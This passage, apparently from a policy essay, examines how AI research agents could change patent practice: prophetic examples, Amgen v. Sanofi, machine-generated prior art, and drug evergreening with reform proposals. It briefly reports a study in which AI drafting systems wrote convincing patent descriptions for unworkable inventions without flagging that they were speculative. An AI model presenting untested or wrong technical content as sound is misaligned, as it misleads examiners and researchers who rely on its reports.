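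Scientists rarely notice the tense, so it is a poor warning that an experiment was never done. Freilich took 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and looked up one publication that cited each of them. In 99 cases, the publication gave no sign that the experiments had never happened. This figure probably overstates the damage, because some of the publications mentioned a patent only as background and did not rely on an invented result.

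Freilich did not test whether the predictions were accurate, but found that owners were more likely to give up patents with more prophetic examples. The odds of abandonment four years after the grant were 9% higher with one additional prophetic example and almost 35% higher with twenty. Perhaps somebody tried the experiments and they failed, or perhaps applicants put less effort into patents they care less about. Patents with more prophetic examples were also narrower and less valuable, and small companies used such examples less than large ones did. That weakens the argument that startups need them, and a startup can file early without inventing any results.

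People wrote nearly all of these patents, long before AI could. The findings show that applicants already describe untested work on a large scale when the law allows it.

### Amgen v. Sanofi and the limits of a broad claim

A research agent can do the same for far more molecules. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* describes "inverse design", in which a scientist specifies the properties a molecule should have and an AI model proposes structures that might have them. Suppose a molecule has four positions where a chemist can attach something, and ten chemical groups could go in each. That gives

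10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 molecules.

Making and testing 10,000 molecules at $2,000 each would cost $20 million. An agent that can write a recipe and a prophetic example for ten cents could describe all of them for $1,000. These prices are invented, but the gap between testing and describing costs is the reason to expect more speculative claims.

The owner might try to claim every molecule that blocks a certain protein, including ones the agent hasn't identified. The US Supreme Court made such claims much harder to defend in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). The drug company Amgen had claimed all antibodies that bind to particular places on a protein called PCSK9 and stop it from interfering with the body's removal of cholesterol. Amgen had worked out the structures of 26 such antibodies, but the evidence indicated that the claim could cover millions more. Its instructions for finding the others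 amounted to making candidates and testing them. The justices unanimously held that this was not enablement. As Rai recounts, they regarded the instructions as little more than "research assignments" that would leave other scientists with "painstaking experimentation".

The ruling limits claims that define a group of molecules by what they do, but it does much less to limit fairly narrow claims that list the molecules' structures. Rai concludes that if chemists can make the listed molecules, and the application suggests some use for at least one of them, the claim will not fail for inadequate disclosure. The application must also state a use, but the USPTO and the courts normally accept almost any use that doesn't contradict known science. An agent that can write out thousands of structures could therefore replace one broad claim that would fail in court with many narrow ones that might not.

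Better AI could also make some broad claims legitimate, because enablement depends on what a skilled person could do at the time of filing. If chemists had a tool that reliably designed working antibodies, they might be able to make the rest of the antibodies Amgen claimed without much trial and error. But the same tool could make those antibodies obvious, in which case nobody should get a patent on them.

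Commentators disagree about whether AI drug companies already file patents too early. Janet Freilich and Arti Rai studied granted patents on drug compounds from more than 100 such companies and found a worrying trend of premature patenting, which they expect to lead companies to abandon potentially useful molecules. The IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a patent attorney's reply on an intellectual property blog, calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of how pharmaceutical patents work. Drug companies of every kind file long before they have tested a molecule in patients, so early filing alone is weak evidence of gaming. It would be more worrying if AI companies did less laboratory work before filing than their competitors.

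Examiners can't easily find out how much of an application came from a machine. Rai found that a separate set of drug patents that probably involved AI disclosed virtually nothing about how the applicants had used it. Applicants may fear that admitting to AI use would raise doubts about whether a person made the invention, or make the invention seem obvious.

### Convincing descriptions of things that don't work

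In 2025 Victoria Fang, Lisa Ouellette and Nicholas Ouellette tested whether AI would write a patent description for an invention that nobody knows how to make. They gave two existing and two hypothetical technologies from fluid dynamics to ChatGPT-4o and two patent-drafting systems, Edge and Vaero. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the experiment.

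The systems generally described the existing technologies in enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, though with some errors. No system found a workable method for the hypothetical ones, and the systems wrote credible descriptions that were wrong or speculative without stating this. Fang, a former patent examiner, said the descriptions would often have satisfied examiners' current level of scrutiny even when they did not meet scientific standards.

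Four technologies from one field are a small sample, and nobody sent the descriptions to a patent office. The systems are also old. Newer ones write better, as the Law360 report of attorneys preferring AI drafts suggests, and they may also solve more of the technical problems. Only better solutions would help an examiner. If the writing improves faster than the science, wrong descriptions will become harder to spot.

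Fang and the two Ouellettes mostly blame the disclosure rules, and the way examiners enforce them, rather than the AI tools. Examiners have little time and often concentrate on whether an invention is new and non-obvious. If they grant a patent that doesn't explain how to make the invention, the patent can obstruct the researcher who later works out how.

### Stricter rules for untested claims

They propose that inventors should have to build some version of an invention before filing, or meet a stricter standard of disclosure. This would stop an applicant from patenting a molecule that exists only as text. But the owner of the 10,000 molecules could make one and claim the rest, so the rule works only if the patent covers no more than the experiments support. The rule would also delay patents for startups that need investors' money to build the first version. Letting applicants disclose more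 instead of building would reduce this delay, but an agent is better at producing fuller disclosure than at anything else.

Freilich would let inventors file first, then give them a grace period to replace their predictions with real results. Applicants would have to label prophetic examples clearly and explain why they expect them to work, and such examples would no longer be presumed to work as written. Labels are easy to add and should reach most readers, including the companies that copy data from patents into chemical databases, but they would not narrow the patent's claims. Written Description's *USPTO should require prophetic examples to be clearly labeled to avoid confusion* (2019) reports that scientists who learn of the practice generally call it bizarre, so they would presumably welcome the labels.

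European practice already puts some of the burden of proof on the patent owner. According to Inf'OGM, a French campaign site, the European Patent Office accepted that a single hypothetical example of how to produce an antibody could in theory be enough to support a patent. But the owner could not show that this example was enough, and the office revoked the patent after a challenge.

Outside experts could catch errors that an examiner misses, but hiring them for every application would be too expensive. At a hypothetical fee of $1,500 each, reviewing the 608,876 applications that the United States received in 2025 would cost about $913 million. Fang and the two Ouellettes suggest using outside experts particularly for highly technical inventions, and using AI to pick out suspicious disclosures for closer scrutiny. They would also extend the nine-month period for challenging a patent's disclosure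 at the patent office. A longer period seems useful for speculative patents, since nobody may discover that a recipe fails until a chemist tries it years later.

The USPTO faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when DNA sequencing machines made it easy to identify gene fragments and applicants claimed fragments whose function they did not know. According to Rai, the office announced in 1999 that it would reject speculative claims that gave no specific and substantial use, and a court approved this in 2005. Congress did not have to act, and the office could take the same approach to molecules that an agent has listed but nobody has tested.

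Even a strict rule would not stop untested descriptions from becoming prior art. Suppose the company files on 10,000 molecules, tests the best 50 and drops the rest. Once the application is public, the other 9,950 descriptions can still count against a patent application from somebody who later tests one of those molecules and finds a cure.

### Publishing ideas so that nobody can patent them

Some companies publish inventions because of this effect, as SoftBank may have done with many of its applications. When a company publishes a description for this purpose without applying for a patent, the description is called a defensive publication. If the coating company discovers a cheaper way to clean its equipment, it may not want to pay for a patent, but it does want to be able to keep using the method. Publishing a few pages costs little and leaves the method free for everyone to use. Holman,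 Kenton and Kelly, in *Top 5 Potential Implications of AI-Generated Prior Art on Patent Law*, mention two services that host such publications, IP.com and Google's Technical Disclosure Commons.

All Prior Art, a website online since at least 2016, tries to publish prior art for every possible invention. Its program recombines text from US patents and published applications into descriptions of new ideas. Its creators admit that most of the results "will be nonsensical", but publishing millions of them costs almost nothing, and a few may describe something real. Cloem, a company, sells a more targeted version. According to *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021), Cloem uses computers to compose the text of thousands of patent claims and offers them as a way to stop others from getting patents. Both projects began before modern chatbots, which could write much more coherent descriptions.

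A publisher could also use this method to get patents. US law ignores an inventor's own publications from the year before filing, but counts them as prior art against everyone else. Villasenor's *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* describes how a company could exploit this. It would train an AI system on the patents and papers in its field, publish a huge database of generated ideas, and spend the next twelve months searching the database for anything worth patenting. Meanwhile, the database would block rivals from patenting the same ideas. The company would usually lose the chance to get patents abroad, because many countries have no such grace period. Villasenor objects that the company would be claiming to have invented things that no person had thought of when the database went online. No company is known to have done this.

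### One generated paragraph as prior art

Suppose a database of ten million paragraphs includes one that names a molecule, gives a recipe for making it and states that it reduces inflammation. Nobody reads that paragraph for three years. Then a small company makes the same molecule, discovers that it slows a kidney disease and applies for a US patent, and the examiner finds the paragraph.

A machine-written paragraph counts as prior art only if it was accessible to the public. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), a US appeals court considered a report that a graduate student had posted on a university web page. Villasenor explains that Groupon had two ways to prove that people in the field could have found the report. It could show that a search engine had indexed the page, or that the site was a prominent forum for the subject. Groupon proved neither, so the report did not count as prior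 art.

A generated database would probably fail the test for a prominent forum, because specialists have no reason to browse millions of pages of mostly nonsense. Whether it would pass the test for indexing is less clear. Villasenor points to a 1989 decision that student papers were not accessible when a library catalogue listed them only by author and title. A paragraph is arguably just as inaccessible if finding it takes a query so specific that no skilled person would think of it. But the court in *Blue Calypso* noted there was no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the report. A publisher could therefore argue that one successful query is enough, and could even publish a list of queries that lead to each paragraph.

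Whether a search would find a machine-written paragraph may depend on the type of invention. A chemist can search for a molecule by its name or structure, and would find a paragraph that gave either in a standard form. But a paragraph about a new way to attach a bicycle basket could use unusual words for every part, and a search for the obvious terms might miss it. AI search will probably find more of these paragraphs over time, which would help examiners but also make more generated text accessible in the legal sense.

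Prior art has to pass an easier enablement test than a patent does. A document that destroys an invention's novelty only has to teach how to make the invention, not how to use it. Examiners may also presume that the document does so. The company would then have to show that the recipe fails, which may be expensive if the recipe is vague. Rai notes that a molecule's structure in a long list can be enough, even if nobody has made the molecule or knows of a use for it. The paragraph about inflammation might therefore block a patent even if it teaches too little to earn one.

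According to Freilich, a document used to show that an invention is obvious does not have to be enabling on its own. Even if its recipe fails, the paragraph could therefore also count against a patent claim to a slightly different molecule.

Villasenor objects more generally that the law measures inventions against the knowledge of a skilled person, which depends on what people know. He argues that text counts as knowledge only if there is evidence that somebody understood its significance. A publisher would reply that the skilled person is a legal fiction. No real chemist has read every patent in the field, but the law presumes that the fictional one knows all the relevant prior art, which the publisher would say includes the database.

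Courts have not settled this question. Under current rules, the company would probably lose its claim to the molecule if the paragraph was easy to find by the molecule's name and the recipe worked. It would have a good chance of keeping the claim if the paragraph was hard to find.

### When blocking a patent helps

If a machine-generated paragraph had blocked the patent on the useless hafnium coating, the public would have gained and nobody would have lost a reason to develop anything worthwhile. A program that listed every small change to known coatings could give examiners a reason to refuse thousands of similar patents, without any change to the law on inventive step.

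The kidney drug is different because most of the spending comes after the idea. Suppose the company still has to spend $300 million on trials, with a 20% chance of success. With a patent on the molecule, a successful drug would earn $2 billion before the cost of the trials. Without it, competitors would arrive sooner and the drug would earn $1 billion. The expected profits are

with the patent: 0.2 × $2 billion − $300 million = $100 million

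without the patent: 0.2 × $1 billion − $300 million = −$100 million

The company would drop the drug, and patients would lose it because of a paragraph that nobody had read. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out some of the company's options. The company might get a secondary patent on using the molecule for kidney disease, and drug regulators protect new medicines from copies for some years, even without a patent. Rai suggests that this regulatory protection may eventually have to replace patents as the main incentive if ideas become cheap to produce and safety testing remains expensive.

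The same database can therefore be useful for coatings and harmful for drugs. A random list is also less dangerous than a targeted one. Few paragraphs in All Prior Art will match a useful medicine, but an agent that listed every close relative of a promising drug could block patents on the molecules that other companies would want to test next.

The pharmaceutical industry worries about this and about its own publications. In October 2026, Quinn's *The Patent Disclosure Trap* warned that AI could help deliver lifesaving medicines but also weaken the economic foundation for discovering them. A month later, Quinn's *AI and Drug Patents* (2026) discussed "super-fast followers", competitors that could quickly analyse a published invention and file patent applications on related drug candidates. *Amgen v. Sanofi* may help them, because a company that can claim only the antibodies it has worked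 out leaves related antibodies open to others. Patients can benefit from a follower's drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. The harm would come if companies stopped paying for first discoveries because they expected to be overtaken too quickly, but so far this is a prediction.

### Which generated text should count

In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether AI-generated disclosures that no human has reviewed should be presumed to work, as other prior art is. Legal scholars disagree. Villasenor would exclude from prior art any database whose contents no person has understood. Yordy would accept AI-generated text in principle but require the idea in it to meet the legal test for conception, the mental step that turns an idea into an invention. Rai opposes a special category for AI and would require all prior art and all patents to meet a minimum level of reliability.

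A test of human understanding would work well against All Prior Art, since nobody could read its millions of paragraphs. It would be harder to apply to a company that paid a chemist to skim 500 paragraphs a day and sign a statement. Examiners would have to investigate what the chemist had understood, often years later and in another country. The test could also wrongly exclude good text. If an agent publishes a clear and correct recipe that any chemist can find, a later patent on the molecule takes away something the public already had.

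Yordy also proposes removing the presumption that prior art works, which seems to address the problem more directly. The test would then be whether the recipe taught a chemist to make the molecule, regardless of who or what wrote it. But examiners have no laboratories, so they might have to ignore some correct documents that they could not prove correct, which would let through more patents on trivial inventions. To keep patents on simple mechanical ideas easy to block, the office could limit the change to chemistry and biology, where predictions fail most often and where losing a patent is most likely to end expensive development.

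If publishers had to mark generated text, honest ones would comply, and examiners could search the marked text separately and treat it with more suspicion. But the mark would be a poor guide to reliability, because somebody who wants to block patents has a reason to leave it off, and a scientist who used AI to write up a real experiment would have to apply it.

Requiring reliable dates would help more. A publisher who has just seen a competitor's application could generate a matching paragraph and put an older date on it. An independent archive makes this backdating much harder. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for example, has copies showing that the All Prior Art site was online in 2016. The patent office could require an archived copy like this for every paragraph in a bulk database and disregard any paragraph without one.

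## Later patents that prolong a drug's protection: evergreening

The first patent on a new drug usually covers its active ingredient, the molecule that treats the disease. The company can later patent the molecule's crystal form, the dose, the tablet, a new use or the device that delivers the drug. Lawyers call these secondary patents. Evergreening means prolonging a product's protection through later patents or through other exclusive rights that a drug regulator grants. Research agents seem well suited to evergreening, because an AI system that can list a thousand variants of a battery coating could do the same for a drug. However, many secondary patents delay competitors by much less than their expiry dates suggest, and some protect improvements that patients want.

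### Four patents on one drug

Suppose a company invents a powder that people with asthma inhale twice a day. It files a patent application on the active ingredient in March 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug in January 2020. The patent would normally expire in March 2030, but the patent office extends it by three years to make up for some of the time spent on trials and FDA review. The company later gets three more patents.

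| Patent | Filed | Expires | What a competitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | March 2010 | March 2033 | Wait |
| Crystal form | March 2016 | March 2036 | Use a different crystal form |
| Counter showing how many doses are left | March 2018 | March 2038 | Design a different counter |
| Taking the drug once a day | March 2021 | March 2041 | Copy the twice-daily version |

The last patent expires eight years after the one on the ingredient, but patients may be able to get a generic, a cheaper copy from another company, before then.

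The company lists its patents in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of patents on approved drugs. Biological drugs such as Humira come under separate rules. According to *Moderating the impact of patent linkage on access to medicines*, companies may list patents on a drug's ingredient, formulation or approved uses, but not on its manufacturing process or packaging. The FDA largely lets companies decide which patents to list.

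For each listed patent, a generic maker can either wait for it to expire or notify the company that it believes the patent is invalid or not infringed by its generic. If the company sues within 45 days of receiving the notice, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic until 30 months after the notice arrived, unless the generic maker wins in court sooner. The company gets this stay automatically, before any judge has reviewed the patent.

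Suppose a generic maker accepts that it must wait for the ingredient patent to expire, but challenges the patents on the crystal form and the counter. If its notice arrives on 1 March 2030, the stay ends on 1 September 2032, six months before the ingredient patent expires, so the stay adds no time. If the notice arrives on 1 October 2031, the stay can last until 1 April 2034 and keep the generic off the market for an extra 13 months, even if both patents turn out to be invalid. Generic makers have a good reason to challenge early, because the first to challenge a listed patent can get 180 days without competition from other generics.

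The company cannot easily get another stay, because a patent it lists after the generic maker has applied to the FDA does not trigger one. An agent that came up with a new patent every month therefore could not keep prolonging the delay this way.

The result of the lawsuit can matter more than the stay. If the generic contains the patented crystal form and the judge upholds the patent, patients must wait until March 2036 for the generic. If the generic maker has found another form that works, it can launch much earlier. The two companies may also settle and agree on a launch date in between. The once-daily patent does not stop anyone from copying the twice-daily drug.

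### Moving patients to a new version

The once-daily patent can still be very valuable. Suppose the FDA approves a once-daily version in 2031. The company raises the price of the old twice-daily version and persuades doctors to prescribe the new one. By the time a generic of the old version arrives in April 2034, 80% of patients have switched. Pharmacists can normally replace a prescribed drug only with a generic that the FDA rates as equivalent, and a product with a different strength or dosage form does not qualify. So they cannot fill a once-daily prescription with the twice-daily generic.

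If the drug has 100,000 patients and a generic saves $3,000 per patient each year, then without the switch the generic would have saved $300 million a year. After the switch, it saves $60 million a year unless doctors move patients back. In both cases, the public record would show that generic competition began in April 2034.

Teva, an Israeli drug company, made a switch like this with glatiramer, an injection for multiple sclerosis. It doubled the concentration so that patients could inject the drug three times a week instead of daily (Patel and Kesselheim 2022). It then raised the price of the old version and marketed the new one to doctors. According to internal documents from December 2015, over three-quarters of patients had switched. Patel and Kesselheim question whether such a slight change deserved new patents. The change did benefit patients, who needed fewer than half as many injections.

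### How much time secondary patents add on paper

*Polymorphs and Prodrugs and Salts (Oh My!)* (Kapczynski, Park and Sampat, 2012) examines the claims of 1,304 Orange Book patents on new drugs that the FDA had approved by 2005. Of the 432 drugs with at least one patent, only 64% had a patent on the active ingredient. Chemists sometimes know a molecule long before anyone develops it as a drug, and by then it is too late to patent the molecule itself.

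They then compared expiry dates, using only secondary patents that did not also claim the ingredient. For a drug with an ingredient patent, they counted the years from that patent's expiry to the expiry of the last secondary patent. For a drug without one, they counted from the date when the FDA's own rules stopped keeping generics out, generally five years after approval.

| What the secondary patent covers | Share of drugs with one | Years added if the drug had an ingredient patent | Years added if it had none |
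|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | 56% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Crystal form, salt or similar variant | 24% | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Method of use | 63% | 4.9 | 10.5 |

Companies filed between 21% and 24% of these secondary patents after the FDA approved the drug, compared with 2% of ingredient patents. They were also more likely to file after approval if the drug sold well. Among the quarter of drugs with the highest sales, 32% had a method-of-use patent filed after approval, compared with 13% in the lowest quarter. For patents on crystal forms and similar variants, the figures were 15% and 3%.

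Patents can raise a drug's sales by keeping generics away, so Kapczynski and colleagues measured sales in the fifth year after approval, before generics could normally compete. They interpret the pattern as a sign that companies try to lengthen their most profitable monopolies. That probably explains part of it, but companies also have more reason to look for real improvements to a drug that millions of people take.

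Patents on devices can add further protection. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a review of the research, cites a study of 49 products that combine a medicine with a device. The study found unexpired device patents on 90% of them, and for 14 medicines these were the only unexpired patents.

Feldman (2018), in *May your drug price be evergreen*, examined all drugs on the US market between 2005 and 2015 and recorded every time a company added a patent or an FDA exclusivity. Of the drugs associated with new patents, 78% were existing drugs. Most companies that extended a drug's protection did it more than once, and the practice was especially common among best-selling drugs.

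The figure could be as high as 78% even if few existing drugs got new patents, because existing drugs far outnumber new ones in any year. Imagine a year with 30 new drugs, all with new patents, and 1,000 existing drugs. If 106 of the existing drugs also get a new patent, they make up 78% of the drugs with new patents, although almost nine in ten existing drugs got none. The finding that companies repeatedly add protection to the same drugs is better evidence of a deliberate strategy.

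Neither study measured how long the patents kept generics off the market. Kapczynski and colleagues left out litigation, and secondary patents often do badly in court. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Primary and Secondary Pharmaceutical Patents in Chile*, a 2009 European Commission inquiry found that most challenged secondary patents were invalidated or narrowed.

### When generics actually arrive

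Lietzan and Acri (2023) criticize these studies in *Solutions Still Searching for a Problem*. They argue that the relevant date is when the first generic of any brand-name product with a particular new ingredient launches, and that researchers should find out what determined it. In the asthma example, that date would be April 2034, not March 2041.

*Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (University of Akron, 2024) makes a similar point about Feldman's public database, which many people cite as proof of evergreening. A drug's nominal protection lasts until its last expiry date, but a generic may arrive well before then. Another University of Akron post examines the database's entry for the angina drug ranolazine and concludes that the entry's problems are typical of the whole database.

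USPTO's 2024 *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study Report* counted the years from FDA approval to the first generic, the measure that critics prefer. It covered 25 approved drug applications with 13 active ingredients or combinations. Each application had between 1 and 27 listed patents. Where a generic had launched, it did so between about 3 and 16 years after the brand-name drug's approval.

The short periods without a generic all belong to later versions of older drugs. Pfizer's Lyrica capsules, for nerve pain and seizures, went almost 15 years without a generic. Lyrica CR, an extended-release tablet of the same drug, was approved in October 2017 and had a generic competitor three and a half years later, in April 2021. Its formulation patents had six years left, but a court had decided that the generic did not infringe them. If we count only the first version of each ingredient, the range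 narrows to about 12.5 to 16 years.

The range also leaves out drugs that had no generic at the time of the study. A study that waits for generics to launch will miss the longest monopolies until they end. For example, the cancer drug Imbruvica was first approved in November 2013, and a court has barred a generic version of its tablet until September 2036, almost 23 years later. The patents on the ingredient generally expire in December 2026, apart from one with an extension. The patents that last until 2036 are secondary patents on tablet formulations, which in this case can add years of protection.

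The number of patents on a drug is a poor measure of how long the drug is protected. The Imbruvica capsule had 27 listed patents but essentially only four expiry dates, partly because of terminal disclaimers, in which the company agrees that a patent on an obvious variant will expire with an earlier patent. A company can also put the same inventions into one patent or several. Some patents may not keep generics out, because a generic maker may not need the patented feature. Generics of Mirapex, a drug for Parkinson's disease, launched while patents on using it for restless legs were still in force, because US law lets a generic maker leave a patented use off the label.

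### Have more patents meant longer monopolies?

*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) reported that the median new drug approved in 1990 had one listed patent, while the median for 2014 was seven. But the average time without a generic stayed roughly constant. Singulair, an asthma drug approved in 1998, had one patent, and the FDA approved a generic 14 years later, on the day the patent expired. Esbriet, a lung drug approved in 2014, had 20 patents that could have protected it for nearly 19 years. Generic makers challenged them, and one launched its version after eight years.

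Durvasula and Ouellette call this an arms race, in which brand-name companies get more patents, generic makers bring more challenges, and the two effects have cancelled out on average. Each side typically spends about $6.1 million to take a large case through trial and appeal, and Durvasula and Ouellette estimate the total annual cost at roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. Many of the patents are evidently worth very little even to their owners. Nearly half of all Orange Book patents lapse early because the owners don't pay renewal fees, which total only $14,470 over a patent's life for a large company.

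Durvasula and Ouellette also looked for signs that drugs with more patents are better, and found none. Those drugs did not clearly gain more approvals for new diseases or groups of patients, but they did gain more approvals for other changes, which the researchers think are more likely to benefit the company than patients.

An opinion piece, IPWatchdog's *Policymakers Are Falling for a Drug-Pricing Myth* (2026), treats the stable averages as good news. It reports that generics typically arrive 12 to 14 years after approval and account for nine out of ten US prescriptions, so companies that try to abuse patents are "failing abysmally". But a stable average does not prove that the extra patents have no effect. Suppose that more frequent challenges would have cut the average from 13 years to 10, and that extra patents brought it back to 13. The average has not changed, yet the extra patents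 have cost patients three years of cheaper drugs. (These figures are invented.)

Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, tried to isolate that effect and found that having several patents on one drug substantially delays generics. More novel drugs got longer extensions, but the extensions led to minimal increases in the development of new drugs. This fits the arms race reasonably well, because an extra patent can help one company delay one generic even if the industry average stays flat.

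### The dispute over the numbers

In a 2022 memo, Adam Mossoff of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, criticized the patent counts of I-MAK, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines, as unreliable. He later pointed out that the USPTO's counts for the same drugs were lower by orders of magnitude. Part of the gap arises because the USPTO counted only granted patents in the Orange Book, while campaigners often include pending and abandoned applications. Mossoff is right to object to counting abandoned applications, because they cannot block a generic.

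But the USPTO did not check I-MAK's or Feldman's data, and it warned that 25 drug applications were too few to support general conclusions. Mossoff's *Drug Patents Do Not Cause High Drug Prices* also uses the two agencies' data to dispute claims about prices, although the USPTO study did not examine prices. IPWatchdog's *The Hudson Institute Memo Draws the Wrong Conclusions* (2022) accepts that the memo may have found real errors in I-MAK's data but says that these errors do not support the memo's conclusions.

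A stronger defense of secondary patents is that some protect real improvements. Some of the 20 patents listed for Ventolin HFA, an asthma inhaler, cover solutions to problems that arose when an international treaty to protect the ozone layer forced companies to replace the gas that propelled the drug. The new gas degraded the inhaler's stoppers, a new stopper material required new valves, and the drug began to stick to the container. Other patents cover features of the dispenser. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, has disputed the listing of one of the 20.

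### What an agent could propose without a trial

Almost all of this evidence concerns patents that people wrote before AI could help much. The drugs in Durvasula and Ouellette's study won approval by 2014. We can therefore only predict what research agents will add, but we can work out which secondary patents they would make cheaper.

Crystal forms are a good candidate for automated evergreening. *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field* recounts that the chemist Walter McCrone wrote in 1962 that the number of known forms of a compound is proportional to the time and money spent looking for them. An agent could predict which forms and salts are likely to be stable, and a robotic laboratory could try to make them, at little cost compared with a clinical trial. An agent can also describe hundreds of formulations and dose counters, although somebody still has to check that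 the powder flows and the counter works.

It is easy to propose a new dose of a drug or a new disease for it to treat, but proving that the drug works that way is expensive. Patent law does not require this proof, and Durvasula and Ouellette note that US examiners are not supposed to ask for data from human trials. An agent could therefore draft patent applications on using one asthma drug for fifty other diseases. But a company can list a method-of-use patent in the Orange Book only if the FDA has approved that use, and approval for a new disease normally requires trials. Without approval, the patents would not trigger a stay or stop a generic maker from selling the drug for asthma. They could still discourage another laboratory from testing the drug for one of the fifty diseases, which may be the greater harm.

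Patents can also block a generic without appearing in the Orange Book. The company in the example sells only one crystal form, and a generic maker can avoid the patent on that form by using another. If an agent found the six other usable forms and the company patented them all, the generic maker would have no form it could use until the first of the patents expired. The FDA lets a company list a patent on a crystal form it does not sell only if the company has test data showing that a product with that form would perform the same as the approved drug. Without such data, the patents would not trigger a 30-month stay, but the company could still sue. Something similar has happened without AI in lawsuits over the cancer drug Revlimid, where the owner asserted three unlisted patents on a crystalline form of the ingredient in addition to its listed patents.

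Cheaper patents would probably change little for best-selling drugs. Suppose a generic would cost a company $1 billion a year in profit, and one more patent has a 2% chance of delaying the generic by a year. The patent is worth $20 million on average, so the company will file whether it costs $60,000 or $6,000. For a drug with $1 million a year at stake, a patent with the same chance of delaying the generic is worth $20,000, and the company will file only at the lower price. Research agents might therefore spread evergreening to drugs with modest sales, where Kapczynski and colleagues found fewer late patents. The owner of such a drug could not justify an expensive lawsuit to defend a patent, but a generic maker might not think a challenge worthwhile either.

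### How AI could make these patents harder to get

The same tools could make many secondary patents invalid, because the test for an inventive step assumes a skilled person who can use the ordinary tools of the field. A US court applied this reasoning in March 2007 to Norvasc, Pfizer's blood-pressure drug. Pfizer had patented a particular salt of the ingredient, and the court found it obvious because a chemist would have reached it by routine testing of known salts. Generics launched the day after the ruling, according to the USPTO's dates.

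Patents on crystal forms have been easier to defend because chemists often cannot predict which forms exist or how they will behave. If every formulation laboratory has software that predicts this well, a form the software ranks first will look routine. Patent offices judge obviousness as of the filing date, so better software will not invalidate older patents. A company with a private agent much better than the usual tools could keep finding forms that others would not find obvious.

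Generic makers can also use agents to search for old documents that invalidate a patent, or for a crystal form that the patent doesn't cover. They could also publish possible uses of a drug before its owner patents them. Durvasula and Ouellette describe a case in which a published trial design defeated a later patent on using a drug to prevent strokes, even though the design was published before anyone knew whether the drug would work. If both sides improve at the same rate, there will probably be more patents and more lawsuits, and the wait for generics will probably stay about the same.

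### India's rule on new forms of old drugs

Section 3(d) of India's patent law bars patents on new uses of a known substance, and on new forms of it unless they are more effective. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ruled that a medicine's effectiveness means how well it treats patients, so a new crystal form that is only easier to manufacture or store does not qualify.

In principle, rules like this could have a large effect. Kapczynski and colleagues estimate that without secondary patents, 36% of the new drugs in their sample would have had no patent protection. The effect in practice seems smaller. In 2017, Bhaven Sampat, who worked on that study, and Kenneth Shadlen compared the outcomes of patent applications in several countries and found that special restrictions in India, Brazil and Argentina had only a limited effect on which applications succeeded. In 2018 they reported that Indian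 examiners were using section 3(d) much more than before, though usually together with other objections. Examiners had also begun to use it against applications for new ingredients, which it was never meant to stop.

The rule can block useful work even when examiners apply it correctly. Kaletra, an HIV drug, first came as a capsule that needed refrigeration. The later tablet could be stored at room temperature, which matters a lot in a hot country with unreliable electricity but does not make the drug treat HIV any better. The rule also removes the reward for testing an old molecule against a new disease, which can cost as much as testing a new molecule.

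### One period of protection per drug

Durvasula and Ouellette would give each new drug a single period during which the FDA approves no generic versions of it. In return, the company would give up its right to enforce patents on the drug and would help generics enter the market when the period ends. The period's length could depend on how much the drug improves on existing treatments. Their proposal builds on bills that members of Congress introduced repeatedly between 2011 and 2016, with up to 48 Republican and 47 Democratic cosponsors. Talha Syed also supports the idea, arguing that the expensive thing to produce is the data showing that a drug works, which patents are badly suited to rewarding.

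This fix would do more than the others in this section to make an agent's secondary patents pointless, because the company could not enforce them, however many it had. The main drawback is that a company would have less reason to improve a drug late in its protected period. For example, a trial of Imbruvica for a complication of transplants might not have been worth paying for with two years of protection left. Lawmakers could keep a separate reward for such trials. According to *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses*, the FDA already grants three years of exclusivity for a new use, or seven for a rare disease. But each separate reward gives companies another way to extend protection, and officials would have to decide which improvements deserve one.

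### Policing the Orange Book

A more modest reform is to keep ineligible patents out of the Orange Book. In December 2024, in *Teva v. Amneal*, a US appeals court ordered Teva to remove five patents on an inhaler for the asthma drug albuterol. The court held that a listed patent must claim the active ingredient, and these patents instead covered parts such as the dose counter.

In the example, the company could no longer list the patent on its dose counter, so that patent could not trigger a 30-month stay. The company could still sue over the patent, but it would have to persuade a judge to delay the generic. The ruling may affect many other products. *Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA*, a January 2026 study of device patents, notes that earlier research found many of them on inhalers. The ruling has little effect on patents on crystal forms of the ingredient, since these still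 claim the drug.

A strict rule treats a trivial dose counter the same as a valve that took years to develop. The owner of a good device patent can still sue but loses the chance to settle the dispute before the generic launches. Generic makers lose the advance notice of these patents that they get from the Orange Book. If a court orders a generic off the market after it launches, patients who switched to it have to change inhalers a second time.

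### Rules on switching patients

Of these reforms, only the single period of protection would do much to stop a company from moving its patients to a new version just before generics arrive. US courts have ruled both ways on this practice under competition law. In 2015 an appeals court stopped Actavis from withdrawing its twice-daily Alzheimer's drug Namenda shortly before generics were due, because the withdrawal would have forced patients onto a once-daily version. In 2016 another appeals court ruled in favour of a company that had repeatedly changed its acne drug Doryx.

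A clearer rule could require companies to keep the old version of a drug available, without an unusual price rise, until generics have been on sale for some time. Companies could still try to persuade doctors that the new version is better. The rule would work equally well whether a chemist or an agent thought of the new version, and nobody would have to judge whether the change was inventive.

Such a rule would sometimes keep a worse product on the market, for instance if the old version had a safety problem that the new one fixed. It would also have conflicted with the ozone treaty. Albuterol inhalers that used an ozone-damaging gas, including cheap generics, had to leave the US market by the end of 2008, and patients had to move to patented replacements. That switch had the same effect on patients' bills as a deliberate one, but preventing it would have kept the gas in use.

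## Many overlapping patents around one product: thickets

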